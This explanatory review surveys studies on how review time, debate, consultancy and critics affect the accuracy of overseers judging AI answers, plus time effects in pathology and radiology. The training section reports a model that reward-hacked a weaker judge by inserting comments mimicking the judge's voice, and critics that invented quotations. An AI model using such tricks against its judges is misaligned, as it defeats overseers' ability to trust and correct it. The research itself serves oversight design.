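Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but in oversight they are rarely equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is $c$ times as bad as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is $a/(1-a)$ divided by $c$. In the example with an AI that is 90% accurate, the longer review is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.35 times as bad as rejecting a right one, ignoring the reviewer's time. This is almost certainly the case when a reviewer is looking for a backdoor in a program.

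### Giving doubtful answers more time

Extra time helps on some answers and may hurt on others, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed dividing it according to the AI's confidence. They assumed that more time makes people more accurate when the AI is unsure and less accurate when it is confident. If so, the best plan is to give the shortest allowed time to every answer the AI is confident in and divide the rest among the others.

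If a share $p$ of the answers is doubtful, the average time per answer is $T$ and the minimum is $t$, each doubtful answer gets

$$\frac{T - (1-p)\,t}{p}.$$

If people average 17.5 seconds per answer and spend the minimum of 10 seconds on each answer they don't doubt, they can spend 25 seconds on each doubtful answer when half the answers are doubtful, or 47.5 seconds when a fifth are.

A second experiment, with 479 participants, tested the rule on 40 students, including 20 the AI was unsure about. The experimenters withheld three of the ten facts from the AI so that people would have something to contribute, and the AI was then right 60% of the time. The last column of the table covers only the students the AI was both unsure and wrong about.

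| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Allocating time according to the AI's confidence made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It helped people reject the AI's low-confidence errors only when they could also see that the AI was unsure. No group saw the AI's confidence and had equal time for every student, so the improvement might have come entirely from knowing the AI was unsure.

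Hiding the AI's answer mattered far more than how the experimenters divided the time. With 25 seconds and no prediction, people correctly judged 61.8% of the students in the last column, compared with 37.5% when they had the same time but saw a wrong prediction. In the first experiment, going from 10 to 25 seconds had made people only 19 percentage points more likely to reject an obvious error. Overseers might therefore gain more from forming a view before seeing the AI's answer than from looking at it for two and a half times as long.

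People who had only 10 seconds for each of the AI's confident predictions accepted 84% of them, compared with 88% in the groups given equal or random time. This went against the rule's underlying assumption that less time would make people accept more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the people with 10 seconds had come to distrust the AI, because they always had the most time to look at its weakest predictions.

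The rule also depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating its accuracy, so Rastogi and colleagues recommend some minimum time for every answer. This dependence is a serious weakness in oversight, because a system that reports high confidence in a wrong answer gets less scrutiny when it needs more, and training that rewards approval could encourage such reports.

### Working under a timer

Real overseers often feel hurried without facing a strict cut-off. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) created this kind of pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. One on-screen clock counted down the session, and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out. The AI recommended the best medicine 60%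 of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the clocks. Choosing an inferior medicine counted as half right. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Help | Clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | |
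| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | |
| AI's answer shown first | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| AI's answer shown first | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Time pressure lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when they worked alone but by only 3 when they saw the AI's answer first. In the second group, however, over-reliance rose by 18 points. These results are consistent because most of the AI's recommendations were good. When inferior and wrong recommendations each make up a fifth of the total, an 18-point rise in following them can lower accuracy by at most about 5 points.

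An organisation that tracked only accuracy or output would notice few problems. At these speeds, hurried people who saw the AI's answer first would complete about 88 puzzles an hour instead of 47, but they would also follow about 21 inferior or wrong recommendations an hour instead of 8.

Time pressure can keep affecting people after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues turned the clocks on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance on answers shown first was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference. People who had worked under the clocks kept working faster after the clocks were gone. If overseers behave the same way, a longer deadline may not restore careful review in people used to a short one.

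Some people also relied on the AI much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of a session tended to continue in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The rest did about equally well either way. Requiring everyone to answer first would therefore take extra time for many people who don't need to.

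Time pressure can make people rely less on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. People usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise. People in a hurry probably stay with whatever answer they already have, which would mean accepting the AI's answer if they saw it first and ignoring its advice, good or bad, if they had already answered.

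### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals show a similar effect, though a small one. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second timer and blurred before the time was up, but the experts could still answer after it ran out.

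Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from the first estimate towards the AI's. If $x_1$ is the expert's first estimate, $x_2$ the estimate with AI help and $y$ the AI's own, the weight given to the AI is

$$\frac{|x_2 - x_1|}{|x_2 - y| + |x_2 - x_1|}.$$

A value of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its figure. The average was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase. If an expert had first estimated 30% and the AI estimated 50%, these weights would give a final estimate of 39.8% without the timer and 41% with it, a difference of about one percentage point.

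The experts also relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They expected the bias to grow under the timer, but their measure of it fell from 0.65 to 0.56. The bias may not have weakened, however. The measure tracks how much further final estimates are from the AI's as the gap between the expert's first estimate and the AI's widens, so it would also fall if hurried experts gave the AI more weight on every image.

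The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others, so giving it more weight helps a pathologist on the first group and hurts on the second. The weight alone doesn't show which effect was larger.

### Twenty minutes of research

Seconds or minutes may be too little time for difficult questions. Recchia and colleagues gave people more time in two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time in both experiments, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

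In the first experiment, 192 people could question the AI for as long as they liked but could not consult other sources. They took about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. Half of them had first read arguments that the AI wrote for both answers. Reading these arguments did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but the people who read them were right more often when the AI was wrong.

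Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer after the AI first gave the wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Longer questioning gives people more chances to find contradictions, but only if the AI contradicts itself.

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions on the web, or roughly 16 hours per person. They rated how likely each answer was three times: at the start, after reading an answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 OpenAI model), and after their research. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

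People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. People may still have caught some of its errors. For example, someone who rejects 30% of the wrong answers and about 11% of the right ones would score 74% overall.

Without the list, the research roughly doubled the odds people gave to the correct answer. But it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims, even if its conclusion didn't follow. In their Lojban example, GPT-4 breaks a translation into parts and explains each one. A person could spend most of the 20 minutes confirming parts that both possible answers share.

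Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and also scored 73% overall. Allowing for guesses, that is equivalent to knowing 46% of the answers, compared with 12% for the non-experts on GPQA. It therefore seems that research time can help with these questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answers lowered the best researchers' scores.

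Later participants in the second experiment could research for longer than 20 minutes and earn $15 for each correct answer, but few took the extra time. More time helps only if overseers can tell they need it, and people who have just found support for a wrong answer may feel they have finished.

Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time helps or harms people whose initial belief is wrong. Such experiments require more judgments as AI improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of AI errors that people catch, researchers would need about 350 wrong answers in each group, assuming the usual statistical standards and independent judgments. If the AI is right 75% of the time, that means about 1,400 judgments per group, or 470 hours at 20 minutes each. If it is right 95% of the time, that means about 7,100 judgments per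 group, or 2,350 hours. Researchers could save time by planting errors, as Rastogi and colleagues did, but people may find planted errors much easier to catch than the AI's own.

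## Debates and consultations with more or fewer rounds

Web research did little to help people who had already seen an AI's wrong answer, perhaps because nobody argued against that answer. In a debate an opponent does, so extra time should help more than it does when people see only a single answer. But most debate experiments with people have used one fixed length, and most debate experiments that varied the number of rounds used AI systems as judges.

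### One round or two

In early experiments on long texts, arguments did not help people answer questions. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. Each argument came with up to three short passages from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could search the full story. They did best when they saw the passages without the arguments.

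In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit. Several workers had said that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so later rounds allowed 90 or 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, and people were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In the main experiment, workers who took longer were no more accurate, and half of those who saw the arguments finished within 57 seconds. An extra half minute is also very little compared with the time needed to read a 5,000-word story.

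The two arguments in this experiment were independent, so neither writer could point out flaws in the other's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used new passages and added a counter-argument to each argument. Sixteen judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each verdict.

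| What the judges saw | Incentive to abstain | Right, first verdict | Right, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | Weak | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Passages and arguments | Weak | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Passages only | Strong | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Passages and arguments | Strong | 60.6% | 64.7% |

When judges had a strong incentive to abstain unless they were sure, they replaced some abstentions with right answers in the second round and gave no additional wrong ones. But people who saw only the passages improved almost as much, so the new passages or the second chance to answer probably helped more than the counter-arguments. Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the first and second verdicts.

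These judges could search the story themselves, which left the debaters with little to add. An overseer who cannot check the evidence directly might depend more on what the debaters bring up.

### Letting the judge decide when to stop

Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with judges who could not see the story. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and as experts who had read the story. GPT-4 played the expert in some of the 413 sessions. The judge could end a session after any round. The table shows how much judges learned, in bits. A gain of one bit means the probability the judge gave to the right answer doubled.

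| Experts | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | Bits gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 |

In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human experts, debates were shorter than consultancies and led to better verdicts. This suggests that an opponent can help a judge more than additional time with one expert. It doesn't show that extra rounds did harm, because judges presumably kept going when they were unsure. Some of the difference may also have other causes, since the researchers added consultancies four months into the experiment, with a partly different group of people.

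Judges in human consultancies saw 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for judges in debates, but consultants who argued for the wrong answer still deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. It is difficult for judges to ask for more evidence when they don't know what is missing, and a consultant can answer many questions honestly while avoiding the one passage that matters.

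Judges sometimes stopped debates too early. Michael and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and found that in 25% of them, about six debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations. If that had corrected all eight or so mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, close to the 92.5% they estimate was achievable.

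This is the most the rule could have helped, and it would also have lengthened debates that judges had already decided correctly. If a quarter of the right verdicts also came after one round, stopping early was no riskier than continuing. A more common mistake was overlooking a clear argument that the honest debater had already made, which judges did in 38% of the wrong verdicts. Rereading the transcript might have helped these judges more than another round.

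### What another round was worth

The judge's score, $\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$, included a penalty of 0.05 per round, so a round raised the score only if it added more than 0.05 bits. Human debates added 0.09 bits per round, for a net gain of 0.04. At that rate, a judge who started at 50%, a score of −1, would reach about −0.89 after 2.7 rounds, which is the average score these judges achieved.

Human consultancies added only 0.01 bits per round, less than the penalty to the judge's score for each round. The average score was −1.24, lower than judges would have received by assigning each answer a 50% probability and stopping at once.

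Judges who were right 74% of the time gained almost nothing by this measure because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who goes from 50% to 95% on the right answer gains 0.93 bits, while the same shift toward the wrong answer loses 3.32 bits. A judge who is always 95% sure must be right at least 78% of the time to gain anything, so 84% accuracy is enough but 74% is not.

A judge with 74% accuracy who reported 74% every time would gain 0.17 bits, or about 0.04 per round over four rounds, which is still slightly less than the penalty. A judge with 84% accuracy who reported 84% every time would gain 0.37 bits, while debate judges gained 0.24. The difference is larger than the gain from an average round, so these judges could have improved their scores more by reporting less confidence than by reading another round.

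All these figures are averages, but a judge deciding whether to continue needs to know how much the next round will add. If three rounds add 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04 bits, the average is about 0.09, but the third round adds less than the 0.05-bit penalty for each round. The experimenters also chose that penalty. An overseer looking for a dangerous flaw might set it at a tenth of that, 0.005 bits, and then even the average consultancy round would add more than the penalty.

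### Three rounds for everyone

Three later experiments fixed the length of debates at three rounds, so they can show whether debate helps people, but not whether a longer or shorter debate would have helped more.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judges, but all their experts were AI systems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and an AI system picked the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues limited transcripts to 900 words. They chose three rounds partly because the earlier judges had stopped too soon, and because a debater needs a second round to criticise an opponent and a third to respond to criticism.

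Judges who could ask questions or make comments between rounds of a debate were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The result is useful for an organisation short of staff time, because reading a transcript once takes less time than taking part throughout.

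The debaters caused most of the remaining errors. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the side with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often repeating earlier ones when a decisive passage was available. Judges missed or misread evidence in 25% of the wrong verdicts, and a verdict could have several causes. A fourth round would have given the debater another chance to find the decisive passage, but would have wasted the judge's time if the debater only repeated itself. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful.

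Accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98% when Khan and colleagues combined six people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones. Six judges do six times as much reading in total, though they can read at the same time. Khan and colleagues did not test whether one judge with six times as long would do equally well.

The judges in these experiments began with no opinion about the story, but real overseers often already have an opinion about what they are judging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with AI systems, which took about 11 minutes per claim.

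In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. Each of the 507 participants judged one claim.

| Experiment | Length | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
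|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Judge decided | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 rounds | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 rounds | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 rounds | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

Debate beat consultancy in all four comparisons. Consultancy still seems to have helped judges who could not see the story, compared with the 50% expected from guessing and the 60% scored by people who saw only the question in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In that experiment, even a dishonest consultant had to quote real passages, and software marked the genuine ones, whereas a consultant discussing supersonic airliners could offer only claims.

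The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one group of about 92 people, out of five groups in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. This group happened to start well below 50%, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups also read debates before a discussion. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helped, but by less than the first group's 16.3-point rise suggests.

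The discussions that followed also gave people more time. Some people talked in small groups with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Others exchanged messages with two AI systems, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was significant. A confidence-weighted vote without discussion reached 65.3%.

### Correcting some judges and misleading others

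Each exchange can change a judge's mind in either direction. Let $A$ be the share of judges who are right before an exchange, $g$ the share of wrong judges whom it corrects and $b$ the share of right judges whom it misleads. Accuracy afterwards is

$$A(1-b) + (1-A)\,g,$$

which is an improvement only if $A$ is below $g/(g+b)$. The results of Rahman and colleagues for people with mainstream views give both rates.

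| | Wrong judges corrected ($g$) | Right judges misled ($b$) | Highest accuracy at which the exchange still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 43% | 13% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 42% | 36% | 54% |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong judges about equally often, but debate did better because it misled far fewer judges who were already right. Judges in both groups started at about 64% accuracy, which is below the limit for debate and above the limit for consultancy, so accuracy rose to 71% with debate and fell to 56% with consultancy.

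If a second debate had the same effect on these judges as the first, their accuracy would rise from 71% to about 74%, and a third would bring it to 75%. Further debates would bring it closer to 76% but never above it. In reality, the rates at which judges switch answers would change. People who have held out against one set of arguments may be harder to persuade, whether they are right or wrong. But the calculation shows how an extra debate can help overseers whose accuracy starts below 76% and harm those who start above it.

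Consultants were more persuasive when they told the truth. When a consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer, the judge switched answers 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. Accuracy in these sessions still fell, from 62.8% to 58.7%, because most judges had started with the right answer, so switching made them wrong.

### Taking advice from liars at chess

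In two informal games of "deception chess" in 2023, a weak player chose moves with advice from three stronger players. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make the player lose. The games represent a situation in which a person asks several AI systems for help without knowing which are honest.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player at very roughly an 800 or 900 level faced a chess program that the organiser put at 1200 to 1300. The player's advisers were closer to 1500 or 1600. By the Elo formula, someone rated 850 would be expected to score about 9% of the points against an opponent rated 1250. The player won, using about two and a half of the three hours they had for the whole game.

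The player won without working out whom to trust, and afterwards gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The player compared the moves directly, avoided anything that looked risky and treated agreement among all three advisers as a good sign. Luck also helped, because the program gave away pawns and the liars spent so long building trust with good advice that the game ended before they could exploit it. One liar made up a danger to discourage a move that seemed strong, but the danger turned out to be real.

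The second player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on the site Chess.com. The limit was again three hours. On move 22, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook, which would let the opponent take the player's queen. The honest adviser called it a terrible blunder, but the player was worried about the clock and captured at once. The player soon lost the game, and said afterwards that they had been sure this adviser was lying.

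There is only weak evidence for the organiser's view that lack of time was the main cause of the loss. Both players used about four minutes per move, and the second game ended with time to spare. Fear of running out of time may have mattered more than the limit itself. The gap in skill was also wider. The second player struggled with chess notation and could follow the advisers' plans for only a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one found it hard to show why his principles applied and the liars' did not. More time might have prevented the blunder on move 22, but the player would still have been unable to follow a longer plan.

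The organiser hoped to run longer games but ran only these two. Having the same opponents play with the same advisers at one hour and at ten hours would test the effect of time much better.

### More rounds for AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to vary the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions. In debates, the judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed about as accurate, while weaker ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. In consultancies, the judges became more accurate with more rounds. An AI system questioned the consultant between rounds, and Khan and colleagues suspect that further questions made the judges less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant said.

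*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar result with debaters trained to win. An AI judge was as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, although the shorter debates gave it less of the material.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see all the text, as a code reviewer can, but were weaker than the AI system that wrote the answer. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three out of five pairs of models, mainly by reducing false positives. The whole improvement came from the critic's opening message. Judges that also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of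 the time.

In the other two pairs, the critic had little to offer because it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its presence also made the judges do less work of their own. Without a critic, one judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had claimed. If human overseers react the same way, a longer exchange could take up time they would otherwise spend checking.

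These judges only labelled finished answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training, where the debaters learn from the verdicts.

### Training against a judge

An AI system rewarded according to a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during training.

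Without a critic, the model learned to trick the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that imitated the judge's voice. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Adding a critic, the same model in a second role, raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

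Kenton and colleagues then tested a third turn, in which the first player replies to the critic. This did not help with the standard judge. They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which is roughly the situation of an overseer who has to decide in a hurry. The weakened judge was less able to work out the answer alone and much easier to fool, but the reply made up for most of the damage. A model trained with this judge and three turns was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and two turns.

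The debaters did not become more honest. The critic routinely invented quotations when it faced the weakened judge, and claimed that the other player had misread the problem. The other player responded with accusations and wrote in capital letters. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both players, so their attempts to persuade it may have partly offset each other.

A judge may be easy to fool because of its own limited ability, rather than because the AI system is more capable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against several AI judges, without debate. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, and this skill was a clearer predictor than the gap in ability between judge and model. With only 12 combinations of judge and model, Wang could not separate the two explanations. If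 the judge's own ability is the main factor, extra time that makes an overseer more accurate would be valuable even if the AI system remains far more capable.

### Longer arguments

The critic in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues could persuade the judge simply by writing a lot. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues now expect that players in debate training will end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

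Khan and colleagues had seen the same weakness in a tournament where AI debaters wrote 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The longer the arguments, the more often the AI judge preferred them. People may be less susceptible. In a trial with human judges, arguments were 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words long. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the trials of this kind, so tripling the length cannot have made much difference. But nobody had trained those debaters over thousands of rounds to exploit a human judge's impatience or fatigue.

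A critic limited to 150 words may also be unable to explain a subtle error, which is the kind an overseer most needs help with. A word limit could therefore deprive a careful judge of the explanation, even if it protects a careless one.

More rounds seem to inform the judge when they add evidence the judge can check and when the other side can answer. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive experts made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, so persuasive skill is not harmful in itself. The risk comes from material that nobody contests or that the judge has no time to check, and each additional round can add more of it.

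This problem hardly arises in the theory of debate query complexity, because the judge reads only the few bits in dispute. The judges in these experiments read everything, so each extra paragraph took up their attention and could sway them. A rule closer to the theory would let both sides write at any length but have the critic name one step or quotation for the judge to check. The judge could then catch an invented quotation by looking it up.

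## Expert review in medicine, law, science and software

Professional reviewers seldom have a critic to point out the one step worth checking. A pathologist searches a slide for a few cancer cells and a referee searches a paper for a mistake, and neither knows whether there is anything to find. Extra time should help with such searches, and researchers have measured how much in several professions. Most studied people who checked medical images, court files or other people's work, so their results are better evidence of how experts search than of how they would judge a system more capable than themselves.

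### A minute or fourteen minutes per slide

CAMELYON16 was a contest for algorithms that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) compared 32 algorithms with pathologists on 129 slides, 49 of which contained cancer. Eleven pathologists had about two hours for the whole set, to imitate the pace of routine work. Another pathologist had no time limit and took about 30 hours.

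| Reader | Time per slide | Slides with cancer found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists with a limit (average) | about 1 minute | 63% | 0.810 |
| 1 pathologist without a limit | about 14 minutes | 94% | 0.966 |
| Five best algorithms (average) | | | 0.960 |
| Best algorithm | | | 0.994 |

The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random slide with cancer as more suspicious than a random slide without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The unhurried pathologist's AUC roughly matched that of the five best algorithms, while the hurried pathologists scored far lower. The unhurried pathologist therefore seems to have needed at most 14 minutes a slide to match those algorithms.

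As review time rose from one minute to 14, or nearly four doublings, the share of cancerous slides found rose by about 8 percentage points per doubling. False alarms were rare at both speeds. The hurried pathologists found 93% of the slides with large tumour deposits but only 38% of those with only small ones, so small deposits left the most room for improvement.

However, only one pathologist worked without the limit. This person may have been unusually skilled, and also had to outline every tumour deposit, which requires a more thorough search than judging whether a slide contains cancer. None of the 11 hurried pathologists had an AUC above 0.884, so time probably explains much of the gap, but a better test would compare the same people with and without the limit. Even with 30 hours, the unhurried pathologist missed more than a quarter of the individual deposits, usually on slides where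 they had already found another deposit.

### Pathologists with AI help

Since 2017, studies have shifted from comparing pathologists against algorithms to comparing pathologists with and without them. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) reports on CONFIDENT-B, a trial at a single Dutch hospital, UMC Utrecht. Pathologists with AI help worked significantly faster, were up to 30% more sensitive and ordered fewer extra chemical stains. The trial did not assign cases at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. UMC Utrecht has since made AI a standard part of its breast cancer work.

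Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, had four pathologists read 105 slides covering several types of cancer, first alone and then with an AI system that highlights suspicious areas. With the system, average time per slide fell from 90 seconds to 61, and false alarms also fell. Sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3% overall, and from 40% to 70% for isolated tumour cells, which are the hardest to spot. The company that sells the system ran the study. Because the unaided reading always came first, some of the improvement may come from practice or memory.

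A highlighted area turns a search into a check, much as the AI's quotations did for people answering QuALITY questions.

The time savings vary widely. *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer* found no significant saving for two pathologists, whose median times were already 15 and 25 seconds per slide. But in *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026) found that the median time on cancer-free slides fell from 49 seconds to 11 in one comparison and from 88 to 6 in another.

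A pathologist who spends six seconds on a slide cannot be searching it as thoroughly as before. When the AI marks nothing, the pathologist is mostly trusting that it missed nothing. That may be reasonable if the AI is accurate, and its help can raise overall accuracy, but the pathologist then has little chance of catching cancers that the AI overlooks. Time pressure can increase this reliance, as it did slightly when Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second timer.

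### Radiologists who read faster or for longer

Few studies vary an expert's time directly. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* describes a small study in which five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and 12 scans of similar difficulty twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists did worse. Five of those 16 misses were in the simplest cases.

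With so few scans, the true increase could be anywhere between about 3 and 30 percentage points. The experiment also tested only a faster pace than normal. An overseer with more time would work more slowly than normal, which could help much less than hurrying hurts. In some laboratory experiments with chest X-rays, radiologists did about as well after four seconds as with unlimited time. They noticed obvious cancers within a quarter of a second and missed some subtle ones however long they looked.

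For complex scans, the benefit of time seems to last longer. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, analysed 5,191 CT scans of the colon read at two English hospitals. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps, the growths that can turn into cancer. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% higher detection rate, which probably means one percentage point on an average of 10.3%. The study compared only seven radiologists, and the slower ones may have been more careful in other ways.

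Radiologists found confirmed polyps or cancers in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day but in only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one hospital, they sped up during the day from about 20 minutes a scan to 16. Detection also fell at the other hospital, where their pace stayed the same, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Obaro and colleagues suspect fatigue. They cannot rule out that radiologists read the most urgent scans first, although both hospitals normally worked in date order.

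They recommend spending at least 20 minutes on each scan and reading no more than four without a break. In AI oversight, fatigue would make hours a poor measure of how much scrutiny a review provides. Ten hours from one tired reviewer could provide much less than two hours from each of five fresh ones, unless one person has to understand all of the work.

Records from ordinary practice don't always show that slower reading is better. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans with reporting discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on those without. But only 27 CT scans had discrepancies, and times varied so much that a true difference of eight minutes could easily have gone unnoticed. Difficult scans also take longer and produce more mistakes, which would hide any benefit of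 spending more time.

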